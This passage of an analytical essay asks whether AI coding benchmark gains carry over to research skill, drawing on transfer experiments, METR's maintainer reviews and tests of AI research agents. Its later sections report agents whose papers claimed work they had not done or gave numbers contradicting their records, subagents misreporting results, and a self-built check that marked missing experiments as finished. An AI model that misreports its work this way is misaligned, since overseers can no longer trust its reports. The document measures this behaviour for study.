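But the gap was easy to reduce. When Yin and colleagues replaced half the mathematics prompts with chat prompts and used the reward model for both, the conversation score rose from 34.3% to 54.0% and the MATH500 score stayed at about 79%. Developers can train one skill without giving up the other if they have a suitable reward for both.

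A language model judged the conversation benchmarks, so the reward model and the judge may share preferences that people don't have. Longer answers could also have skewed the scores, but on a second benchmark that corrected for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still scored well above the model trained on checked mathematics (77.0% against 62.8%).

The lesson applies less directly to research. People's preferences determine whether a chat reply is good, and a developer can collect many of them. But a research decision is good if it turns out to be right, perhaps months later, and even experts may disagree about it at the time. A reward model trained on experts' opinions could teach a model to make proposals that experts like, but those proposals might not lead to better research. The overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured would also be a risk.

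### New ability or better use of existing ability

Almost any reward improved mathematics performance, which raises an older dispute about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the gain on reasoning tasks comes from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce before training. Tu and colleagues found mixed evidence for this "sharpening" view.

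One way to test whether training added new solutions is to give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. The pass@k score counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If the original model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and the trained model in 50%, the trained model leads by 40 points with one attempt. With 32 attempts, the original model has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9³²), so the two are almost level. The lead should shrink like this as k grows if training only made existing solutions more likely, but it should persist if training added new ones.

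Yin and colleagues ran this test on 90 AIME problems. Their trained models outperformed the original at every number of attempts up to 32, whether the reward came from answer checks or from a reward model. This is evidence against a strict version of the sharpening view but doesn't refute it, because 32 attempts would usually miss a solution that the original model finds once in 500.

The coding results from Mohsin and colleagues at first seem to be stronger evidence that training added new ability, because the gain was larger when the model had more attempts. Over the two stages of training, the score on their 270 held-out issues rose by 11 points with one attempt, from 31.9% to 43.0%, and by 14 points with eight attempts, from 46.7% to 60.7%.

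However, another of their results suggests that varied instructions could already get the model, before this training, to do much of what the trained model does without them. They ran the original model eight times on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, each time with a different instruction on how to approach the problem. It solved 61% of the issues in at least one run. In eight attempts, the trained model solved about 62% of the same 500 issues, 230 of which it had trained on, though the two sets of solved issues may differ. Training seems to have taught the model to vary its approach, and an evaluation that only repeats the same prompt would have counted this as new ability.

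The Surge AI teams also attribute their gains mostly to better use of existing knowledge. Mehta and colleagues say the original Kimi model largely had the knowledge it needed, and that training taught it to finish the work. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that practice made their model more reliable at applying what it had already learned.

This dispute matters for forecasting how long the gains can last. If training mainly concentrates existing ability, progress from it should slow as the trained model's score on one attempt approaches what the original model could reach with many attempts. Further gains would then require a better base model. If training adds ability, developers could keep improving models just by adding more environments. The evidence fits a mixture of the two, but it is uncertain which contributes more.

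Sharpening may be even more useful in research than in coding. A programmer with a good test suite can run a weak model a hundred times and keep the attempt that passes, but a researcher with a hundred proposals has to choose among them without an easy way to check them. The pass@k score doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts a success whenever any attempt is correct, even if no one could tell which.

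### What determines how far a skill carries

The results conflict less if a task's distance from training depends on how the model can work as well as on the subject. Shibaev and colleagues stayed inside one project but removed the tools and the chance to work in steps, and most of the gains disappeared. Ritchie and colleagues changed the subject from office work to software but kept long tasks with tools, and part of the gain remained. Skills such as keeping track of requirements seem to carry over when the new task lets the model use them.

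Hu and colleagues' results for law and medicine show that a task's subject still matters. Research would differ from most coding tasks because it involves specialist knowledge and starts without a specification.

Training method explains some of the remaining conflict. Besides their own result, Mehta and colleagues cite experiments by Chu and colleagues (2025) and Huan and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning carried over better than imitation did. But imitation can carry over too. It raised the scores of Mohsin and colleagues' model on every benchmark where the model could solve anything. Its effect also depends on the starting model. Ivison and colleagues found that training on existing collections of worked examples lowered Qwen 3.5's performance by as much as 10 points but raised that of the older and weaker Qwen 3 8B by as much as 9.

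Model size alone is a poor predictor of how well the trained skill carries over. Hu and colleagues saw losses in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but Yin and colleagues saw broad gains in mathematics and code at 4 billion. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model gained 9.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while a newer 27-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3. They attribute this to the larger model's strong starting point, which left less to improve. Large gains in small open models may therefore overstate what the same tasks would add to a leading commercial model.

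Variety helps, but training on a narrow set of tasks can still produce much of the gain. Ivison and colleagues trained copies of the same 9-billion-parameter model on other collections, including SWE-smith, which consists almost entirely of software-engineering tasks. Training on SWE-smith raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite, which covers a wider range of work, by 10.8 points. That is two thirds of the 16.2-point gain from the more varied collection. The two collections also differ in size and difficulty, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

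Grader quality had a similar effect. A language model classified 76% of Ivison and colleagues' generated tasks as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. Training on the unrepaired tasks raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score from 49.4% to 59.8%, which was most of the gain from training on the repaired collection, which raised it to 65.6%.

Commercial models train by reinforcement learning on many kinds of environment, so the favourable experiments are probably the better comparison for them. Their coding gains probably reflect more than practice at one format, but are unlikely to carry over in full to other tasks. In the office-work experiment, training raised scores by 17.5 points on office work and by 5.8 points on software. The second gain is about a third of the first, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

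### Whether any study tested research skill

None of these experiments tested research skill, because no model chose a question, designed an experiment to answer it, or decided from the results whether to continue. SWE-Marathon comes closest among the benchmarks because some of its 20 tasks involve machine-learning engineering, but these tasks mainly test the implementation part of a research project.

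Mohsin and colleagues tested whether a model can tell a correct fix from a wrong one, a skill closer to interpretation. They gave each version of their model the same collection of fixes and had it write tests to judge them. After imitation training, the model rejected 73.0% of the wrong fixes. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct fixes, it rejected 78.0%, and with an added reward for tests that catch wrong fixes, it rejected 87.4%. Rewarding only correct fixes therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement in judgement, and the rest came from rewarding judgement directly.

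That skill was also weaker on errors unlike those in its training. The fully trained model rejected 91% of faulty fixes made by methods it had practised on, but only 74% of mistakes that other models had made naturally. Mohsin and colleagues could train and measure this judgement because SWE-bench's tests had already established which fixes were correct. New research results have no such answer key, so a developer would first have to find another way to reward a model for doubting the right things.

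## Comparing work that tests can grade with work they cannot

The transfer experiments scored nearly everything automatically, so they can't show how a model's work looks to a person who has to use it. Two other comparisons address this more directly. One compares test suite results with a human reviewer's judgments of the same finished patches. The other compares how models perform on tasks where they can easily check their own work and on tasks where they can't. Both use models as their developers released them, so differences in training between two copies of a model can't explain the results.

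### Patches that pass the tests but aren't ready to use

A patch for the calendar bug could return the right date in every case and still be unacceptable to the library's maintainers. The hidden tests would not detect whether it repeated code already in the library, ignored the project's style rules, or left the documentation describing the old behaviour.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) describes a small first comparison. METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the testing tool hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the issues in a basic harness and couldn't see the tests. It passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

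METR's researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, looking for five kinds of problem. They found no attempt that a project could merge into its main code without further work.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
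| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The attempts that passed were much better at the core function but not clearly better at anything else. If that holds in larger samples, a rising test score is poor evidence of progress on the other four rows. The passing attempts were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

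Four passing attempts are too few to estimate a merge rate. If reviewers accepted half of all passing patches, they would still reject all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the two projects, which are large and mature and have stricter standards than most software.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study that fixed several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from five AI models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

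The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favoured the models. In the 2025 study, all four passing attempts had too few tests, so the request to overlook missing tests may have prevented many rejections.

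Reviewers can also reject good work. To measure how often this happens, METR mixed in 47 patches that human developers had written for the same issues and that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated these patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections probably concerned final details on which reviewers differ. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by the human rate:

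adjusted merge score = share of issues with a mergeable patch / 0.68

A model with mergeable patches for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test score doesn't need this adjustment because the human patches had all passed the automatic grader.

On average, the adjusted merge score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Readers can calculate the underlying averages from these two gaps, because the adjustment changes only the merge score, and can calculate the yearly gains from METR's growth figures in the same way.

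| | Test score | Merge score, unadjusted | Merge score, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five models | 57.6% | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Gain per year | 28.0 points | 12.5 points | 18.4 points |

The test score was therefore about 1.7 times the share of issues the model could resolve to a project's satisfaction, even after allowing for strict reviewers.

METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline, which rests on 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true baseline acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

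METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid fix, but it hadn't picked those patches at random. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark's tasks. If the models failed all of those tasks, and maintainers would have accepted their patches for them as often as other patches, the adjusted merge score would rise by about 9 points and the gap would shrink to about 15. This is a high estimate, because models pass some of the faulty tasks. A substantial level gap remains after each of these corrections on its own, and it also appeared in all three projects.

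Memorization of the benchmark could have made the measured gap too small. A model that has memorized the original fix can submit something close to what the project merged, which should make its submission more likely both to pass the tests and to be accepted by maintainers. It would not have this advantage on new issues.

### Whether the gap grew

The adjusted merge score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. The evidence for this difference in growth is much weaker than the evidence for the difference in level. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, which includes zero, and the estimate depends heavily on which patches are counted. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

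| Patches compared | Average gap in points | Yearly growth of the gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The third row includes only models that led the field when they came out, which removes GPT-5. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models. Because GPT-5 was also one of the newest models in the study, including it lowers the end of the merge trend. Without it, the estimated growth in the gap falls by more than half and the standard error more than doubles. The remaining data are about equally consistent with the gap growing by 28 points a year and shrinking by 20.

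In scikit-learn, the merge score instead rose faster than the test score. The estimated difference is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the reversal could be due to chance. But scikit-learn is one of only three projects, and a general tendency for the gap to grow should be visible in most of them.

Even if the gap really grew by 9.6 points a year, the data are consistent with maintainers accepting a constant share of passing patches, so the growth doesn't show that newer models write worse code for each test they pass. On average, the adjusted merge score was 58% of the test score (33.4 / 57.6). If that share had stayed the same throughout, a test score rising by 28 points a year would have raised the merge score by 16 points a year, and the gap would have grown by 12 points a year, slightly more than it did. With a constant share, a forecaster could multiply the test score by a fixed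 factor instead of applying a discount that grows each year.

The reasons for rejection also suggest that quality improved, though unevenly. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without correctly solving the issue. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but it produced working patches with poor code quality for many issues on which 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Test scores would show a large gain from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 and a small one from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, while the maintainers' decisions showed the opposite.

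### The same gap as a time horizon

METR also converted both standards into 50% time horizons, using estimates of how long each issue would take a person.

| Model | Horizon when tests decide | Horizon when maintainers decide | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
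| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

The ratios look much worse than the gap in percentage points because most SWE-bench issues are short and success falls only slowly as they get longer. A moderate drop in the success rate therefore greatly shortens the task length at which success is 50%, often to lengths with few tasks. METR does not describe adjusting for the 68% human baseline in this part, so strict reviewing may also explain some of the difference.

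METR considers the direction and rough size of the level gap robust but draws no conclusion about the trend. The ratio rises from 2 to 20 and then drops back to 6, and the 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months. The gap in growth rates looks much larger when comparing the first and fourth rows than when comparing the first and last.

The models may still be able to write acceptable patches. Each one submitted a single version without feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality, and it presents the result as a warning against a naive reading of scores. The study does not cover models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

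The comparison covers only the implementation part of a research project. A maintainer can judge qualities that tests cannot grade, but is still judging a finished answer to a question that somebody else asked and described.

### An estimate for tasks that models can check

METR's two studies compare different ways of judging the same work. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt compared different kinds of work in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He considered easy-to-verify software tasks that need few ideas beyond those already on the internet. Rebuilding an existing command-line tool is a good example, because the model can run the original and compare outputs.

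Greenblatt estimates that the 50% time horizon of current models is about 20 times as long on such tasks as on METR's task suite and similar collections, and he finds a factor well above 100 plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. Because the 4 was a forecast and the 20 is his estimate of what he later found, the difference between them measures the error in his forecast and doesn't show that the gap grew fivefold.

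The factor of 20 isn't a benchmark result either. Greenblatt directly estimates that, as of 1 March 2026, the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, if they could spend about as much on computing as a person would cost. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 11 hours on METR's suite. One working month (167 hours) is 15 times that, and three working years (about 6,000 hours) is more than 500 times.

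Part of his evidence comes from his own experiments, in which he gave AI agents two software projects that he thinks would take people 3 to 30 years. He judged that the agents completed the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of work. In one project, the result was close to a large commercial program, or better in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. He describes the code quality as low. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and had to remind the agents of their priorities and push them to continue. Since he hasn't said what the projects were, nobody else can check these judgements.

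He also cites a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. Drawing on an outside critique, one commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* objects that the compiler covers only the easier parts of the job, copies the hard parts of those, and is over 100,000 times slower than a real one. If so, the compiler is a weaker example of years of human work than its size suggests. Passing tests may still leave a program far from replacing the one people use, or a patch far from mergeable.

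In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a model has to write a program that does the same thing as an existing one. It can run the original and see its documentation and a set of test cases, but not its source code. According to *Monday AI Radar 22*, Claude Opus 4.0 managed a task of 650 lines of code, Opus 4.5 one of 1,200 and Opus 4.6 one of 7,700. Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, and gives an estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for an unaided engineer to do the same. The line counts don't match, so the two summaries may describe different programs or count lines differently.

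Two to 17 working weeks is 7 to 60 times the 11-hour horizon. That range includes Greenblatt's factor of 20, but one completed program doesn't establish a 50% success rate, and the estimate of person-time is also wide. MirrorCode makes a large gap credible but doesn't determine its size.

The METR horizon in this comparison is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* argues that horizons on METR's suite depend more and more on which tasks the suite contains. At high scores, a few unusual tasks that models still fail can lower the horizon, and replacing those tasks would change the factor of 20 even if the models stayed the same.

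Greenblatt considered whether models would do as well on METR's tasks with a better harness. He thinks this would make a moderate difference at most, and that the models lack some of the abilities those tasks require. In his view, most of the gap comes from differences in how easily a model can check its work and improve it in small steps.

### Checking during training and checking at work

Easy checking can help the developer, who can reward good attempts in training and compare versions of a model with little effort. It can also help the model while it works on a task. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes how the model first builds a set of tests, then repeatedly changes its program and reruns the tests until more of them pass. The tests reveal many of its misunderstandings and bad choices before they do lasting damage. On tasks that are harder to check, the same model often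 doesn't notice its mistakes.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose each hour of work carries a 1% risk of a mistake that ruins the project. The chance of success after n hours is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 69 hours, the model's 50% horizon. Now suppose the model can run tests that let it find and repair 19 out of 20 such mistakes. The remaining risk is 0.05% an hour, and the 50% horizon grows to about 1,386 hours. This is 20 times as long, although the model makes mistakes just as often as before. If it repaired 39 out of 40, the horizon would double from there.

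Greenblatt notes that in practice a 50% horizon mostly reflects differences between tasks, because a model nearly always succeeds at some and nearly always fails at others. He thinks the horizon at 90% success is much shorter. The calculation therefore doesn't explain his factor of 20, but it shows that self-checking could produce a gap of that size without any difference in training.

One effect can occur without the other when the trainer can check a result but the model can't. Greenblatt divides tasks by whether the trainer and the model can each check the result. The examples in this table are illustrations.

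| Kind of task | Trainer can check cheaply | Model can check while working | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Yes | Yes | Rebuild a tool by comparing outputs with the original |
| Checkable only from outside | Yes | No | Find the cause of a strange result when the trainer planted it |
| Hard to check | No | No | Decide whether duplicate documents deserve a month of work |

Trainers can reward models for the first two kinds of work but not for the third, so the possibility of a reward can't explain a difference in performance between the first two. Greenblatt's impression is that performance differs much more between the first and second kinds than between the second and third. If he is right, a model's ability to check its work during a task matters more than being rewarded for that kind of work in training.

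METR's suite gives some support to this reading, because a program scores every task in it. Developers could in principle train on similar tasks, as they can on the ones Greenblatt studied. The factor of 20 is therefore a difference between two groups of gradeable tasks. Developers may still have trained more on tasks that take fewer resources to check, so training could account for part of the difference.

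A forecaster also can't use the factor of 20 as the distance between coding ability and research skill, because research tasks could be further from METR's suite, or closer to it, than easily checked software tasks are. Multiplying the 20 by the ratio of about 6 that METR found for Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't make sense either, because that ratio comes from short bug fixes and nobody has measured how maintainers would judge the work on METR's suite.

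The two effects can reinforce each other. Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write better tests from a specification, which made it better at correcting itself afterwards. Developers can therefore use training to improve self-checking, and the improvement will help most on tasks where the model can write a meaningful test.

### The objection that these tasks divide easily

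A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers another explanation for the very long horizons. Large projects with good tests are often easy to divide. The commenter defines a project's horizon as the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people, each working on it for only T hours, could complete it. By this definition, a project that would take one person a year may have a horizon of a few days.

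Rebuilding an existing program suits such a team. A newcomer can pick one failing test, run the original program to see what it should do, write the missing part and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. The next person can do the same without understanding the whole program. The team can divide the search for security flaws in a similar way, with people looking in different places and then concentrating on the promising leads.

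The commenter also predicts that a huge team working like this would make many mistakes in anything the tests don't cover and would write code that is hard to maintain. AI agents that rebuild programs seem to fail in about the same way. The commenter thinks models succeed on the longest tasks mainly because those tasks are easy to divide, and less because of training on gradeable tasks, so models should do less well on long projects that are hard to hand over.

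Greenblatt broadly agreed. He accepted that the horizon might well be only a few days on this definition, and said that his own harness mostly works by dividing tasks. But he said his estimate doesn't assume unlimited labour, because the agents' computing costs were between 1% and 100% of what a person would cost. He also suggested that AI systems with a one-week horizon on this definition, which could match a team whose members each stay for one week, could speed up AI research considerably, while an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. The commenter agreed that the effects could be large.

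Divisibility is hard to separate from self-checking, because a good test suite helps with both. It shows a worker what went wrong and shows a newcomer what remains to be done. Still, a task can have one property without the other. Greenblatt mentions that software with many interacting parts and software built around difficult algorithms are hard to build step by step, even when a program can check the finished product. Sorting a thousand documents by quality, by contrast, is easy to divide, but checking the result takes a lot of work.

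Neither side of the exchange has reported experiments that separate these differences. Running the same model on a MirrorCode task with and without access to the tests and the original program would show how much checking during the work helps, since the model's training would be identical. Comparing well-tested projects that divide easily with ones that don't would show the effect of divisibility. Without such results, the relative importance of the three causes remains a matter of judgement.

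### What each cause implies for decoupling

If training is the main cause, the gap between coding scores and research skill should grow as developers spend more on gradeable tasks. New benchmarks offer only limited protection against overestimating real-world performance. Kwa argues in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that to make a gradeable benchmark that doesn't overstate this performance at all, its makers would essentially need more realistic tasks than the developers have for training.

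Greenblatt thinks that models' "taste", meaning their instincts in cases that aren't straightforward, is poor and improves substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He thinks taste comes mainly from pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. He guesses that progress from pretraining is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. This is an impression from using the models, and he adds that unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026 could change it.

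A gap caused by training could also close if developers found a usable reward for work that tests can't grade, perhaps by using a language model as a judge. METR made this point in its 2025 study and also noted that the models made real but incomplete progress towards good documentation and tests. Skills that tests can't grade might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point, and the March 2026 results can't rule that out.

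A model that uses tests well to check its own work has a real ability, and a forecaster should expect it to do long programming jobs wherever good tests exist. But the ability helps less when each check requires a training run, as it would in the project on duplicate documents.

This cause could produce a growth gap even if developers stopped adding new training tasks of this kind. As the calculation above shows, halving the share of mistakes that a model fails to repair doubles its horizon. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argues that each doubling is easier than the last, because a model that could always notice and repair its mistakes would have no upper limit on its horizon. Horizons on easily checked tasks could then grow at an increasing rate while the model barely improved at deciding which experiment to run.

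Greenblatt lists some research that would benefit directly: writing efficient code for a precisely specified experiment, building well-defined internal tools, and experimenting with prompts or harnesses where a cheap benchmark exists. He thinks most current AI research doesn't qualify, because the experiments are expensive or because it takes judgement to come up with the idea, design the test or interpret the result. He expects very high performance on easily checked tasks alone to bring a moderate speed-up before other work becomes the bottleneck.

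Some research that tests cannot grade now can also become easy to verify. If researchers find small, cheap experiments that reliably predict the results of large ones, a model can use them to check its ideas. Choosing those experiments would take research skill at first, but the model could then reuse them many times.

Whether a project can be split into separate pieces mainly affects how to interpret a long time horizon. A model that completes a month-long project in hundreds of separate pieces hasn't shown that it can work on one difficult problem for a month. Some parts of research can be split up, such as running the same experiment with many settings, but the decision to drop a line of work may depend on how a dozen earlier results fit together. A forecaster who treats a month of separate tasks as equivalent to a month on one problem will overestimate the model's ability to run a research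 project.

For a fixed set of tasks, this produces mostly a level gap, because the tasks don't get easier to divide over time. The gap can become a growth gap if the benchmark changes. Once a suite becomes too easy for models, its makers need longer tasks that a program can still grade, and rebuilding existing software is one of the easiest ways to get them. If each new version contains more of these projects, the measured horizon will rise faster than it would have on the old mix of tasks. A forecaster who combines results from several suites into one trend should check whether the later tasks are easier to test and divide than the earlier ones.

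## Measuring research skill directly

Most tests of AI research skill resemble coding benchmarks. An agent tries to speed up a training run or raise a small model's score on a set of questions, and a program measures the result. These tests cover implementation and some of the design. Somebody has to judge the research itself to find out whether an agent draws sound conclusions or drops a bad idea in time.

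Conferences already judge research, but their verdicts are unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. One AI-written paper reached the main proceedings of a language-processing conference in 2025, but that is little evidence of how often the system behind it does good research.

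### Two papers that the original authors graded

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an agent the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked each paper's authors to grade the result. The first question was whether changes to a language model's weights can measure and control the traits that make up its "persona", or stable pattern of behaviour. The second was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy because new data differ from its reference examples. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source harness OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and web access.

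The agent did all the engineering. It repaired rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People only fixed one bug in the harness and later asked for clearer writing. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. Its literature reviews impressed the original authors, who said its first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

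The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. In the first, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer called this potentially circular, and found the choice of traits and the small training sets poorly justified. In the second, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, saw them fail and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer described as "proof by example". The agent instead proposed an alarm that closely resembled published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

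The faults were in the design, the interpretation and the choice of next steps. A test suite would have caught none of them, because the code ran and reproduced the numbers in the papers.

Both projects went wrong early, according to the logs. For the first paper, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. For the second, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new ones in the remaining 110 hours before the original deadline. The agent consulted AI reviewers throughout, and they found many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats, and it finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

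People who expect coding to teach general habits give backtracking as an example. This agent backtracked in the way programming rewards, by rerunning an experiment or correcting a statistic, but it did not abandon a failing approach and start the project again.

Two failures can't establish a low success rate. An agent that wrote acceptable papers on 30% of such questions, which was the surveyed colleagues' median estimate, would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7² = 49%). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the full reviews, which raise objections specific enough for other experts to assess.

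Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and again saw no novel contribution, which makes a faulty harness a less likely explanation. Sol found a real dataset, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test one properly. The study has no comparable results for earlier generations of models, so it is evidence of how much research skill current models have, but not of how that skill has grown.

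### Fifteen follow-up projects

Newer models have since attempted more projects, though mostly in the physical sciences. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 projects cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The scientists set the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. The agents saw all of these conditions in advance and had no time limit.

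A conventional test suite couldn't grade this work because about half of the projects explore an open question, such as how much hardware noise an algorithm can tolerate, and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer it. So a language model, GPT-6 Astra, checked each paper, with its code and logs, against the conditions. The table shows results for the six proprietary models. Three open-weight models did worse on the project conditions.

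| Model | Integrity conditions met | Project conditions met | Papers that passed the whole integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |

None of the 135 papers met every condition, partly because the rule is strict. An agent that met each of 20 independent conditions 84% of the time would meet all of them in only 3% of projects. Many failures were also formal, since 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments. But 83 papers missed scientific targets that the scientists had set, and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation.

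The integrity failures matter more for research. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 papers claimed work the agent hadn't done. Kirgis and colleagues found no such problem in their two finished papers. Subagents had misreported results five times, but the main agent had been instructed to check their work and caught each case.

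Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. It then built a completion check from the script's list instead of from the plan, so the check reported all 41 runs as finished while four planned experiments were missing. Self-written tests help when a model rebuilds a program because the model can correct its misunderstandings by comparing its work with the original, but this check repeated the script's omission.

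GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring model, so the scores may exaggerate its lead. Nobody has carried out these follow-ups by hand, so we don't know how many of the conditions a scientist's first draft would meet.

### Progress hidden by a failing verdict

Models may be improving even when they all score zero. One researcher tested this by asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs debate which handwritten digit an image shows. The programs take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six, and one program argues for a false answer.

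The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met, with three attempts per model. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so a pass/fail measure makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. Some of the later failures were nearly correct. In GPT-4.1's and o3's versions, for example, errors such as a missing minus sign could turn the lying debater into a helpful one.

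This is a good argument against reading repeated failure as a lack of progress, but the task is mostly implementation. The experiment had a published description and a known answer, and newer models may have seen more discussion of it in training. The result can't establish that judgement improves as gradually.

Lee and colleagues' results are better evidence on that point because their projects had no known answer. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60% of the project conditions, Opus 5 met 67% and Opus 5.5 met 80%, although none produced a valid paper. Some conditions only require the model to produce files or follow a prescribed procedure, so the rise reflects both better judgement and better attention to instructions.

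The researcher with the 12 models also argues that some research work that looks ungradeable today may become trainable once models produce attempts that are partly right. In 2023, attempts at the debate task were so poor that no grader could have usefully ranked them, and the task would have looked impossible to train on. The same 14 requirements later separated better attempts from worse ones.

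### Getting more from each experiment

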